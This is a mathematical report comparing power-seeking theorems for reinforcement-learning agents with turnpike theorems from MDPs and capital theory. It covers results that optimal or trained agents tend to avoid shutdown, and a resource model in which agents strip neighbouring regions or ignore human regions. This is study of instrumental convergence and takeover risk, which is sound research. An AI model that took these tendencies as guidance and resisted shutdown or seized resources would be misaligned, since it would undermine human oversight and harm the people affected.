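Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that a policy can produce from the same starting state. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and no state that appears in the distributions in D or D′ appears in any other non-dominated recurrent state distribution. Then, for most distributions of reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an average-optimal recurrent state distribution. The proof uses the matching argument again.

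The second condition rules out overlapping alternatives, such as the extra route to Y in the earlier example, so φ can exchange rewards between D and D′ without changing the value of the remaining alternatives.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a state x where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can also stay forever in another state, average-optimal policies tend not to end up staying in x. In the proof, D′ contains only the option of staying in x, and D contains every other recurrent state distribution. Swapping x with the other state maps D′ to a copy inside D, and the overlap condition holds because D and D′ together contain every recurrent state distribution. If the agent can stay forever in a third state, some orbits have a strict majority against x.

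The corollary restricts where the agent stays, but not which states it passes through on the way. Turner and colleagues use the example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room. Average-optimal policies tend not to keep the robot there forever, but they may well send it through that spot. An agent can't leave a terminal state, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering. The paper's conclusion about shutdown therefore covers the action that causes shutdown as well as the state itself.

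For other choices of action, the theorem is most useful when the two actions lead to separate sets of recurrent state distributions. If the agent can reach the same distributions after either action, knowing which distributions are best does not determine which action it should take.

Turner and colleagues also note that irregular randomness can prevent an exact copy. A small amount is enough in an invented variant of the five-state MDP, where each move from the junction has a 1% chance of ending in the dead end. The dead end still offers a 100% share of time in one state, while north and south now each offer a 99% share in one state and 1% in another. Rearranging the states cannot turn the dead end's option into either of the others, so the theorem does not apply. But right is still better under exactly the same reward functions as before, those in which north or south gives more reward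 than the dead end.

### Decision rules that need not be optimal

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore also define a version of POWER that uses only the policies an agent knows. In an environment with five final states and independent uniform rewards, their formulas give 1/2 for an agent acting at random, 3/4 for one that can reach three of the states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five.

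Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting result to non-optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any rule that takes a parameter θ and chooses among outcomes with some probability. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else whose components we can permute. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every θ that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. As before, this permutation matches each parameter that favours A with a different one that favours B, so in every orbit at least as many parameters favour B as favour A.

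This definition skips the step from option sets to rewards. The 2021 proof uses a copy of the options to guarantee that a swap will change the agent's choice, whereas the 2022 proof assumes this change and leaves anyone applying the theorem to show that a particular decision rule satisfies the assumption.

The later paper also strengthens the bound. A rule is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, n permutations meet three conditions:

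- Each one turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
- The resulting parameters are all in the set of permitted parameters.
- No two of the n permutations ever produce the same result from parameters that favour A, even when they start from different ones.

If m members of an orbit favour A, each of the n permutations maps them to m members that favour B, and no two permutations produce the same member. At least nm members therefore favour B. Of the members that favour A or B, at least n/(n + 1) favour B.

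A simplified version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: death, eating a cherry and eating an apple. If their utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the orbit has six members. The table lists utilities in the order death, cherry, apple.

| Death is best | Swap death with cherry | Swap death with apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

Each of the two permutations in which death is best has two partners in which survival is best. These four partners are all different, so an agent that maximises utility survives under four of the six permutations. An agent that minimises utility also survives under four, since death has the lowest utility in only two.

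Turner and Tadepalli give examples of rules that do not involve maximisation. One takes a number from 1 to 6 as its parameter and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random. This rule meets the definition trivially because it is more likely to choose survival than death for every parameter. But a rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, even though survival has more outcomes, because changing the parameter does not change its choice.

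Another example is a learning rule in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can choose among five first actions. The rule tries actions, records their rewards and then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. It is four-fold retargetable from the action "down" to the other four, so at least four times as many parameters favour those four as favour "down".

This can conflict with keeping options open, because which side has "more options" depends on what the parameter assigns rewards to. Suppose the player dies unless it goes down. If the parameter assigns rewards to first actions, the four-to-one bound favours actions that lead to death. If it assigns rewards to later outcomes, surviving leads to the larger set, and an optimal player would go down under most reward functions.

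For a player that maximises the reward of the final screen after 1,000 steps, Turner and Tadepalli compare screens that require leaving the first room with those that do not. The bound is n to 1, where n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down. This bound does not automatically carry over to learning algorithms. DQN never learns to leave the first room, so rearranging the rewards elsewhere can't make it leave. Better exploration makes an algorithm easier to retarget here, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms are easier to retarget in general.

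### Trained agents

A trained agent's goals depend on its training, so it may be unable to learn some members of an orbit. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, restrict the count to the training-compatible goal set, which contains the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. These goals conflict once the coin is elsewhere.

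They consider an agent in a new state where it can shut down or continue. Shutting down leads to a state that gives its reward only once, like a terminal reward, whereas Turner and colleagues' dead ends give reward at every step. If the agent continues, it can reach other states and return to them repeatedly. All rewards are nonnegative.

Let q be the reward for shutdown and c the reward of one of these recurrent states. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to that state under a policy that reaches it and keeps returning, counting a visit at the next step as 1. If shutdown is strictly best, then q > Vc, because continuing is worth at least Vc. If V > 1, then q > c as well. Swapping the two rewards makes continuing worth at least Vq and shutdown worth only c, so the agent should then continue.

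The argument does not need a copy of a whole option set, because repeated visits and non-negative rewards do the work. Each recurrent state with V above 1 supplies another permutation. They produce different reward functions because each puts the high shutdown reward in a different place. With n such states, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. (Strictly, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives this share within each orbit, leaving out ties.)

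A higher discount factor can increase n. If the agent reaches a state after k steps and then stays, V is γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). By this formula, only states one step away qualify at γ = 0.5, while states up to 22 steps away qualify at γ = 0.9.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar argue that rearranging rewards among unvisited states therefore leaves the reward function compatible with training. This seems to need a further condition that they do not list. An action the agent never tried in training might lead to an unvisited state. If the rearrangement places a large reward there, that action could become better than what the agent did in training, and the new reward function would no longer be compatible. The step works if the agent could not have reached the states whose rewards change from any training state.

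Later work has used retargetability as a measure without extending the proof. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) suggests, as an intuition, that a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable over many permutations.

Krakovna and Kramar turn the count into a probability by assuming that training selects a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Other weightings can give a different probability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* frames the question in terms of degrees of belief about which reward function an agent has, and these need not be equal for every reward function in an orbit.

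## The turnpike theorem for finite Markov decision processes

The power-seeking theorems concern rearrangements of an agent's running rewards. The turnpike theorem applies to the same kind of MDP when the running rewards stay fixed and only the terminal reward changes, so it covers agents that earn the same rewards along the way but want to end up in different states. As long as enough steps remain, each agent takes an action that is also optimal over an infinite horizon.

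Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved this for discounted rewards and gave an upper bound on the number of steps needed. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gave a short proof that relies on discounting, which makes a distant terminal reward count for little. The proof doesn't use support prices or a comparison path.

### Shapiro's theorem

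Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Let r(s, a) be the running reward for taking action a in state s, and W(s) the terminal reward for ending in s. Write Wₖ(s) for the best expected discounted total from s with k steps left. With no steps left, the agent collects only the terminal reward, so W₀ = W. Value iteration then works backwards from the end:

Wₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E Wₖ(s′)],

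where s′ is the next state. The optimal actions with k + 1 steps left are the ones that attain this maximum. The value of an endless plan, V\*, satisfies the same equation with V\* on both sides, and it does not depend on W.

Each round of value iteration brings Wₖ closer to V\*. If the two differ by at most c in every state, then replacing V\* with Wₖ changes the value of each action by at most γc, so the value of the best action also changes by at most γc. Let ‖W − V\*‖ be the largest difference between W and V\* in any state. Then, for every state s,

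|Wₖ(s) − V\*(s)| ≤ γᵏ ‖W − V\*‖.

In the infinite-horizon problem, the value of each suboptimal action in a state s is less than V\*(s). Because there are finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest such gap, Δ > 0.

Now let K be large enough that Wₖ differs from V\* by less than Δ/2 for every k ≥ K. For any such k, with k + 1 steps left, an action that is suboptimal in the endless plan is worth less than V\*(s) − Δ + Δ/2 = V\*(s) − Δ/2, while an optimal one is worth more than V\*(s) − Δ/2. So the agent never chooses the suboptimal action, which proves the theorem.

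The turnpike integer N is the smallest number of remaining steps from which this always holds. (Piunovskiy's figure is one lower because he counts the steps left after the decision.) Unlike Radner's bound, Shapiro's theorem also restricts when departures from the turnpike can occur. In a plan of any length, they all fall in the last N − 1 steps.

### A running reward against a terminal reward

In an invented example, an agent at a start state must choose between a mill and a vault, and then stays in the one it chose. The start state gives no reward, the mill gives a reward of 1 per step, and the vault gives only a terminal reward w when the plan ends. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the mill is worth 9 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ in a plan of n steps, and the vault is worth w × 0.9ⁿ.

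| Steps in the plan | Mill | Vault, w = 100 | Vault, w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.51 | 34.87 | 348.68 |
| 23 | 8.11 | 8.86 | 88.63 |
| 24 | 8.20 | 7.98 | 79.77 |
| 44 | 8.90 | 0.97 | 9.70 |
| 45 | 8.91 | 0.87 | 8.73 |

The mill is the better choice in plans of at least 24 steps if w is 100, 45 steps if w is 1,000, and 67 steps if w is 10,000. No single threshold works for every w, because a large enough terminal reward can outweigh the mill in a plan of any given length. Radner's planners have no running reward, so multiplying the terminal reward by ten doesn't change which plans are optimal.

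The general bound is somewhat loose. In an endless plan the start is worth 9, the mill 10 and the vault 0, so Δ is 9. For w = 100, the largest difference between W and V\* is 100, at the vault. The proof requires 100 × 0.9ᵏ to be below Δ/2 = 4.5, which first happens at k = 30, so it guarantees that the mill is the best choice only for plans of 31 steps or more.

A small refinement, worked out here, removes the slack in this case. The agent's choice depends only on the difference between the values of two actions, so raising all terminal rewards by the same amount changes nothing. We can therefore measure the error by its span, which is its highest value minus its lowest. A round of value iteration multiplies the span of Wₖ − V\* by at most γ, and suboptimal actions are ruled out with n steps left once

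γⁿ × span(W − V\*) < Δ.

For w = 100, W − V\* is 100 at the vault and −10 at the mill, so the span is 110. The condition first holds at n = 24 for w = 100 and at n = 45 for w = 1,000, and both values are exact.

### Permuting the terminal reward

Terminal rewards also have orbits. In the example with w = 100, the orbit has three members, since the 100 can be at the vault, the mill or the start. Their turnpike integers are 24, 1 and 2, respectively. The third is 2 because the agent cannot return to the start, so a one-step plan earns nothing whether it goes to the vault or the mill, and the two tie. With 24 or more steps, all three agents choose the mill.

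The same happens in any finite discounted MDP. Permuting W does not change its span, and V\* does not depend on W, so every member of the orbit satisfies

span(W − V\*) ≤ span(W) + span(V\*).

The same number of steps is therefore enough for every terminal reward in the orbit. In the example, the right-hand side is 100 + 10, which again gives 24. So all the agents with terminal rewards in the same orbit agree about early actions, whereas the power-seeking theorem guarantees agreement only for at least half of them.

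This agreement is complete only when the endless plan has a single best action in each state. Suppose a second mill replaces the vault and also gives a reward of 1 per step. If two agents have small terminal rewards at different mills, each goes to the mill with its own terminal reward, so they disagree at the first step however long the plan is. The theorem still holds, because both choices are optimal in an endless plan. Piunovskiy notes this limitation and calls the theorem useful when the optimal action is unique.

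### Discount factors with very large turnpike integers

The turnpike integer matters for rolling-horizon planning, in which a planner solves a finite problem, takes the first action, and solves the problem again from the new state. The finite problem needs to be long enough for its first action to be a good one. Lewis and Paul (2019), in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat the turnpike integer as a function of the discount factor. The integer is finite at each discount factor, but it grows without limit near certain values, except in some exceptional MDPs. Lewis and Paul warn practitioners who choose their horizon using a single estimate of the discount factor.

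An example from Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, shows how this happens. One option pays −1 now and 1 at every later step. The other pays 1 now and −1 at every later step. All terminal rewards are zero. In an endless plan, the patient option is better when γ is above ½, but in a plan of n steps it is better only if

γⁿ < 2γ − 1.

As γ falls towards ½, the right side approaches zero, so n must grow. The formula gives N = 4 at γ = 0.6, 6 at 0.51, 9 at 0.501 and 13 at 0.5001. When γ is ½ or less, N is 1. In terms of Shapiro's proof, the two options become almost equally good as γ approaches ½ from above, so Δ approaches zero and the agent needs a longer horizon to identify the better one.

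Feinberg and He call a discount factor irregular if the set of optimal policies changes there. One policy may replace another as optimal, or an additional policy may be optimal only at that value. On any closed interval of discount factors below 1 that contains no irregular points, N has an upper bound. Lewis and Paul had already proved this, but Feinberg and He give a shorter proof and correct the argument for a related theorem. Also, for any ε > 0, removing some set of discount factors with total length less than ε leaves a single bound on N for all the rest.

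An irregular point does not always cause trouble. In another of their examples, an agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, or collect a reward of 2 and move permanently to a state that gives ½ per step. The terminal rewards are 1 in the first state and −½ in the second. The best action in an endless plan changes at γ = ⅔, yet N is 1 at every discount factor. This is because, at γ = ⅔, V\* exceeds the terminal reward by 2 in both states, so the span of W − V\* is zero and ending the plan does not change which actions are best.

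N can also be large because a reward is far away. Suppose an agent can idle at the start of a chain of m states or walk along it to the last state, which gives a reward of 1 per step. If fewer than m steps remain, the agent cannot collect any reward, so idling is as good as walking. N is therefore m at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Feinberg and He prove that N is at most the number of states when the discount factor is small enough, and this chain shows that their bound cannot be lowered.

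Discount factors close to 1 can cause a different problem. Feinberg and He compare an option that gives a reward of 0.75 and then 0.5 per step with one that gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. In an endless plan, the alternating option is better at every γ below 1, but only slightly when γ is near 1. In a plan with an even number of steps, the alternating option ends on a 0, which can make the steady option better. Their formula gives N = 29 at γ = 0.9 and N = 527 at γ = 0.99, and N grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

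### Value losses without discounting

Shapiro's proof fails when γ is 1, because value iteration may not shrink the effect of the terminal reward. The value-loss method from capital theory can be used instead. The derivation below was worked out for this report and starts from the standard equation for average reward.

Let g be the gain, the highest long-run reward per step, and assume that it is the same from every state. The relative values h(s) measure how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another, once the average reward is taken out. They satisfy

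g + h(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + E h(s′)].

Define the loss of an action as its shortfall in this equation:

loss(s, a) = g + h(s) − r(s, a) − E h(s′).

No loss is negative, and every state has at least one action with zero loss. These zero-loss actions are the turnpike.

Now add up the rewards of a T-step plan. Each running reward equals g + h(s) − E h(s′) minus the loss. In the sum, every h term cancels except the first and last, so the expected total reward, including the terminal reward, is

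Tg + h(s₀) + E[W(s_T) − h(s_T)] − L,

where L is the expected total loss.

For comparison, take a plan that uses only zero-loss actions. Its total is at least Tg + h(s₀) plus the lowest value of W − h. The optimal plan's total is at most Tg + h(s₀) plus the highest value of W − h, minus L. Since the optimal plan must do at least as well,

L ≤ span(W − h).

If d is the smallest positive loss of any action, the expected number of steps off the turnpike is at most span(W − h)/d. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the plan or the starting state. A single run can have more steps off the turnpike than this, but the probability of exceeding ten times the bound is at most a tenth.

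One example is a hill whose base gives a reward of 1 per step. Above the base are five stages, one move apart, where the reward per step is 0. The agent can return to the base from any stage in one move. The terminal reward is 5 at the top stage and 0 elsewhere. The gain is 1. If h is 0 at the base, it is −1 at every stage, because the agent must spend one step with no reward to get back. Each upward move has a loss of 1.

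W − h is 0 at the base, 1 at the first four stages and 6 at the top, so the bound is six steps off the turnpike. An agent that starts at the base with more than five steps left stays there until five remain and then climbs, and those five steps are off the turnpike. It earns T + 1, compared with T for staying at the base. If the terminal reward were 4, climbing would earn the same as staying, and the bound of five would be exact.

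The argument has the same parts as the additive version in capital theory:

| Capital theory | MDP |
|---|---|
| Highest sustainable utility, u\* | Gain, g |
| Value of stocks at support prices, p\*·k | Relative value, h(s) |
| u + p\*·(k′ − k) ≤ u\* | r(s, a) + E h(s′) − h(s) ≤ g |
| A loss of at least d in each period outside the tolerance | A loss of at least d for each off-turnpike action |
| Comparison path that reaches k\* and stays there | Plan that uses only zero-loss actions |
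| Cost of reaching k\*, su\* − U | Expected h at the end of the comparison plan, minus h(s₀) |

The right side of the capital-theory inequality was su\* − U + p\*·(k₀ − k_T). The corresponding MDP expression contains −h(s₀) from the comparison plan and +h(s₀) from the optimal plan. These terms cancel, so the starting state drops out. The expression also includes the difference between the two plans' terminal rewards, and the span bounds the total.

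The MDP version needs no value-loss lemma because a finite MDP has only finitely many losses, so there is a smallest positive loss whenever any action has a positive loss. The relative values also don't have to be linear, whereas the value of goods at support prices is linear because each good has a fixed price per unit.

The assumption of a single gain excludes cases like the earlier example, where the gain without discounting is 1 at the mill and 0 at the vault. Choosing the vault takes one step, but the agent then gives up 1 in every later step, so no fixed loss can represent that choice.

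### Earlier forms of the bound

*The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2012) surveys earlier bounds of this kind for stochastic economies, where the expected number of periods spent beyond a given distance from the turnpike has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the horizon. Many of the proofs assume that being farther than that from the turnpike always causes at least a fixed loss. For Markov chains, Kolokoltsov and Yang credit the discounted theorem to Shapiro and the undiscounted one to earlier work by Kolokoltsov.

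Their theorems concern games between two players with opposed interests. They assume that, whatever the players do, the next state falls in a certain region with at least a fixed probability density. Then the total cost of a T-step game differs from T times the average cost by at most a constant independent of T. This inequality is close to the first half of the derivation above. Their results do not include the specific bound, the span of W − h divided by the smallest loss, but it is simple enough that others may well have stated it.

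Kolokoltsov and Yang also distinguish two meanings of "turnpike". In one theorem, the players' strategies stay near the stationary ones until close to the end of the game. In a second, the probabilities of being in each state stay near a fixed distribution, except near the beginning and end. The second theorem needs more assumptions, including a unique pair of optimal strategies in each state. The loss bound above is about actions, so we can't infer from it alone which states the agent will be in.

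As worded, the theorem on strategies gives a single cut-off that holds for every possible final cost. The proof supports this only for final costs of limited size, because the effect of the final cost shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, so a larger one takes longer to fade. A larger final cost also takes longer to fade in the mill and vault example.

### Periodic environments

The loss bound limits the number of off-turnpike steps but not their timing. An invented example with two rooms shows that, without discounting, these steps need not be near the end. Moving to the other room earns a reward of 1, and waiting earns ½. The terminal reward is 1 in the first room and 0 in the second.

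The turnpike is to move at every step. An agent that always moves alternates between the rooms, so whether it ends in the first room depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. If it would end in the other room, it should wait once, which loses ½ and gains 1. It can wait at any step, so waiting at the first step can be optimal however long the plan is. No turnpike integer therefore exists, even though no optimal plan contains more than one wait.

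For any discount factor γ between ½ and 1, however, the agent strictly prefers to take the loss from waiting at the last step, and the turnpike integer is 2.

Piunovskiy gives a condition that rules out such cases when γ is 1. The value of having one more step, Wₖ₊₁ − Wₖ, must approach the same value from every state as k grows, so its span must approach zero. The two rooms fail this condition because an extra step is worth ½ from one room and 1½ from the other, and these values swap each time k increases by one.

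Under this condition, Piunovskiy proves that the policy an agent uses early in a long plan must be average-optimal. The long-run reward of that policy and the best possible long-run reward both lie between the lowest and highest values of Wₖ₊₁ − Wₖ, so they differ by at most the span. Every policy that is not average-optimal falls short of the best possible long-run reward by at least some fixed amount in at least one state. Once the span is smaller than that amount, the agent cannot be using such a policy.

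The condition holds if the best average reward is the same from every state and no average-optimal policy produces a periodic pattern of states. It also holds if there is some state that the agent has a positive probability of occupying after a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts and whatever it does.

The conclusion is weaker than Shapiro's in one way, because an average-optimal policy can waste reward in states that it soon leaves for good. On the hill, a policy that climbs from the third stage to the top before returning to the base is average-optimal because it stays at the base in the long run. The loss bound does include those wasted steps.

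Piunovskiy's own example of failure is a random walk towards a finishing line, where distance plays the role of the horizon. I. Sonin had conjectured that, far enough from the finish, the walker should use only the actions with the highest reward per unit of distance. In the example, one action moves 2 units and gives a reward of 2. The other moves 2 units with probability 1 − ε and 3 units with probability ε, and gives a reward between 2 and 2 + ε. The first has the higher reward per unit, but the second is the only optimal action at every odd distance, however large.

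To see why, suppose ε is ½ and the second action's reward is 2.25 (values chosen for this report). The first action never changes an odd distance to an even one. Because of how the walk ends, an even distance is worth 1 more than an odd one, after allowing for the distance itself. Each use of the second action loses 0.25 on average and has a 50% chance of making the distance even. From far away, the walker needs two tries on average, which lose 0.5 in total, to gain 1. Starting early is best because it leaves time for more tries.

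So the walk has only about two off-turnpike steps, but they come at the beginning. The failure concerns their timing, and the value-loss argument still limits their number. Piunovskiy proves the conjecture under further conditions. These hold, for example, if every action can move both the maximum distance and one particular shorter distance that has no common factor with it.

### When only the final state matters

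Suppose every running reward is zero. With discounting, V\* is zero in every state, so all actions are optimal in an endless plan and Shapiro's theorem rules out none of them. Without discounting, g is zero and h can be the same everywhere, so no action has a loss. If the mill gives no running reward, an agent goes to the vault when its terminal reward is there, and to the mill when the same reward is there instead, however long the plan is.

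Radner's planners also care only about the end of the plan, but they do share a turnpike, because the total stock of goods can grow, unlike total probability. To show this, we construct a von Neumann economy from an MDP. Each state is a good, and the probability of being in that state is the stock of the good. Taking action a in state s is an activity that uses one unit of good s and produces goods in proportion to the probabilities of the next states.

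Those probabilities add up to 1, so each activity produces as much in total as it uses. With a price of 1 for every state and a growth factor of 1, all activities break even. The factor δ in Radner's multiplicative argument is then 1, so the inequality allows any number of periods off the turnpike. The targets don't cause this problem, since the expected terminal reward doubles when all the stocks double, as Radner requires.

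In the corn and tools economy, a planner who strays early has less to work with in every later period, whatever the target. An MDP agent that wanders for a hundred steps still has a total probability of 1 to distribute among final states, although some of those states may now be out of reach. Wandering itself lowers the agent's return only if there is a running reward, but a very small one is enough. If the mill gives a reward of 0.01 per step, the vault gives a terminal reward of 100, and γ is 0.9, the mill is the better choice in every plan of 67 steps or more.

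## Every target or most targets: what each theorem ranges over

The turnpike theorems for growing economies and for MDPs hold for each target separately. The planner's own target determines how long the best plan can stay off the turnpike. Only the power-seeking theorem counts over targets, by comparing the reward functions in an orbit with one another. It leaves open what is optimal under any particular one.

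The two statements compare as follows:

| | Turnpike theorem | Power-seeking theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The value of final stocks | Which states get which rewards |
| Admissible targets | Homogeneous and positive on the von Neumann ray; usually, more of a good is never worse | Any reward function over states |
| What the theorem counts | Periods off the turnpike | Members of an orbit |
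| Exceptions among targets | None | Up to half of those with a strict preference, and any number of ties |

"Every" sounds stronger than "most", but neither theorem implies the other, because the turnpike theorem covers a much narrower class of targets.

### Six final stocks

The second version of the corn and tools economy is small enough to count. In this invented example, the planner starts with one unit of corn and one tool, plans for two periods, and runs a single activity in each period at the highest level the stocks allow. A balanced first step leaves two pairs of corn and tools for the second period. An unbalanced first step leaves only 0.6 of a pair, because one of the goods is scarce. The final stocks of corn and tools are:

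| Second activity | After a balanced first step | After either unbalanced first step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (4, 4) | (1.2, 1.2) |
| Corn-heavy | (6, 1.2) | (1.8, 0.36) |
| Tool-heavy | (1.2, 6) | (0.36, 1.8) |

We now treat the six final stocks as states with arbitrary rewards and, to fit the average-reward theorem, assume that the planner stays in the final state forever. If one state has reward 1 and the others have 0, a balanced first step is better in three cases and an unbalanced one in the other three. If all six rewards are different, there are 720 ways to arrange them, and each kind of first step is better in 360. Swapping the two stocks in each row turns either set of options into the other, so the power-seeking theorem applies in both directions and gives a tie.

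A balanced first step is strictly better for every target in Radner's class. Each stock in the right-hand column is 0.3 times the one beside it, so a homogeneous target gives it 0.3 times the value. A target in this class also gives (4, 4) a positive value, so the best stock on the left is worth more than three times the best on the right. The swap does not produce an exception, because it would make each smaller stock worth more than the larger one beside it, and the resulting target would not be homogeneous.

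The order of the stocks is also enough, without homogeneity. Suppose a stock gets a higher reward than another whenever it has at least as much of both goods and more of one. Then (4, 4) gets a higher reward than all three stocks on the right. Only 44 of the 720 arrangements meet this condition, and all 44 favour a balanced first step. Reversing them gives 44 arrangements in which smaller stocks get higher rewards, and all 44 favour an unbalanced first step.

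### Containment and copies

Free disposal changes the result even for planners who want less. Suppose the planner can throw goods away at the end to reach any smaller stock in the table. From (4, 4) it can then reach all three stocks on the right, so a balanced first step now allows all six stocks, while an unbalanced one still allows three.

| Rewards | Disposal at the end | Balanced strictly better | Unbalanced strictly better | Ties |
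|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| Any | Yes | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Rise with stocks | Yes or no | 44 | 0 | 0 |

When every option after action a′ is also available after action a, the best option after a is at least as good, whatever the rewards:

V_a(r) ≥ V_a′(r) for every r.

This is much simpler than the matching argument, which gives V_a(φr) ≥ V_a′(r). The two sides of that inequality use different reward functions, so it doesn't show whether V_a(r) ≥ V_a′(r). If the option set of a contains that of a′, then V_a(r) ≥ V_a′(r) for every reward function r, possibly with equality. If it contains only a permuted copy, the inequality is guaranteed for at least half of the reward functions.

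Christian Tarsney makes a similar distinction in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*. His agents choose between decision trees, each of which offers a set of lotteries over final outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no region of possible utilities. If one set of lotteries strictly contains another, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger, so that the agent can improve on each of its lotteries whichever direction it prefers, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. If the larger set contains only a copy of the smaller one with the outcomes permuted, he shows only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set.

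One of his examples shows why an extra option may not help. The first choice gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent pick either (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first choice's lottery into one of the second's, so the second choice contains a copy of the first plus one extra lottery. But the extra lottery benefits only agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would take the second choice without it. Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 still take the first choice, and the two preferences are equally likely.

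A check done for this report suggests that this example also contradicts a claim by Turner and colleagues. They state that the larger set has a strict majority in some orbit if it has a non-dominated option outside the copy. When the three outcomes are states in which an average-reward agent stays forever, the lottery (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) is a non-dominated option outside the copy, yet every orbit splits evenly. The claim appears to need another condition when moves involve chance. The "at least half" result is unaffected.

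Tarsney uses containment to argue that survival is useful for most goals. A destroyed agent can no longer affect the world. If a surviving agent could produce the same result by doing nothing, survival offers every lottery that destruction offers, and usually others. Doing nothing plays the same role as free disposal in the economy. Tarsney acknowledges that the argument is somewhat idealised. It fails if the agent's goal distinguishes between being idle and being switched off.

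We can add such an option to the five-state MDP, where 12 of the 20 reward assignments counted earlier favour right and 6 favour left. If we add a move from the junction to the dead end, going right gives access to all three resting places. The 12 assignments still favour right, but the 6 that favoured left become ties.

### Permutations that stay within a class

The framework in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* can describe targets for which more is better. Turner and Tadepalli allow parameter sets that are not closed under permutation, and they define a parameter's orbit inside such a set as the permutations of it that remain in the set. If the set contains only reward functions that increase with stocks, the orbit of a function with six different rewards has 44 members instead of 720.

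The condition for n-fold retargetability concerns parameters that favour one set of outcomes, here those that follow an unbalanced first step. No reward in the restricted set favours these outcomes, so the condition holds vacuously for every n. The bound then implies that a balanced first step is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit for every n, and hence for all of it. This conclusion is correct, but the permutations add nothing to the proof, because verifying the condition already requires knowing that no admissible target favours an unbalanced step.

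A target can stay within the class if we permute the values of goods instead of the rewards of whole states. Suppose a planner values each unit of corn at 3 and each tool at 1. Swapping these values gives another planner who prefers more to less, and both planners start with the balanced activity.

Turner and Tadepalli use a reward of this kind for the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end. A player that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. One that explores three more rooms can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They give the items different positive values and argue that swapping the values of the key and the sword can make a player leave. But no swap is needed if the player can reach all four results and maximises reward. Leaving is then best for every choice of positive values, because a sword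 and a key together are worth more than a key alone.

### A model of resources between the two

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an early formal treatment of the subject, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a universe divided into regions that change according to an agent's actions. The agent allocates resources among the regions, and each period's allocation produces resources for the next, as in growth theory.

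*New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two of the model's predictions. Agents trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking resources by force or other means. A powerful agent leaves regions occupied by humans alone only if its utility function gives intrinsic value to the state of those regions. The second prediction covers the class of targets that are indifferent to the region, and it requires no count over orbits.

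A simplified example, invented for this report, shows how the model relates to the two theorems. An agent has two units of resources and a home region. It can leave a neighbouring region intact, or use one unit to strip it and gain three, ending with four. It then puts its home region into one of five states, which require 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and leaves any remaining units unused.

If rewards depend only on the home region, stripping the neighbour is optimal for every reward function, because the agent can reach any home state with four units that it can reach with two. Stripping is strictly better if the best home state requires three or four units. This containment depends on the agent being able to leave resources unused.

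If rewards can also depend on the neighbouring region, there are eight possible outcomes, three with the neighbour intact and five with it stripped. The two sets no longer overlap, so the larger contains a copy of the smaller but not the smaller set itself. When the eight outcomes all have different rewards, stripping is best in five eighths of the arrangements. A permuted reward may also give the intact region a specific value. If the agent can reach a home state worth 10 with two units and one worth 16 with four, it leaves its neighbour alone whenever it values keeping the region intact at more than 6.

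In the same environment, stripping is optimal for every reward function or only for most, depending on whether those functions can include the neighbouring region.

### What the rewards apply to

Reward functions over states already restrict the agent's goals, because two plans that pass through the same states get the same reward even if their actions differ. Rewards can also be defined on state-action pairs, or on whole histories of states and actions.

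The two-period economy has nine histories, because any of three first activities can precede any of three second activities. If the rewards of the histories are arbitrary, each first activity is best for a third of the arrangements of those rewards. The balanced activity therefore loses its advantage, and one of the two unbalanced activities is best for the other two thirds.

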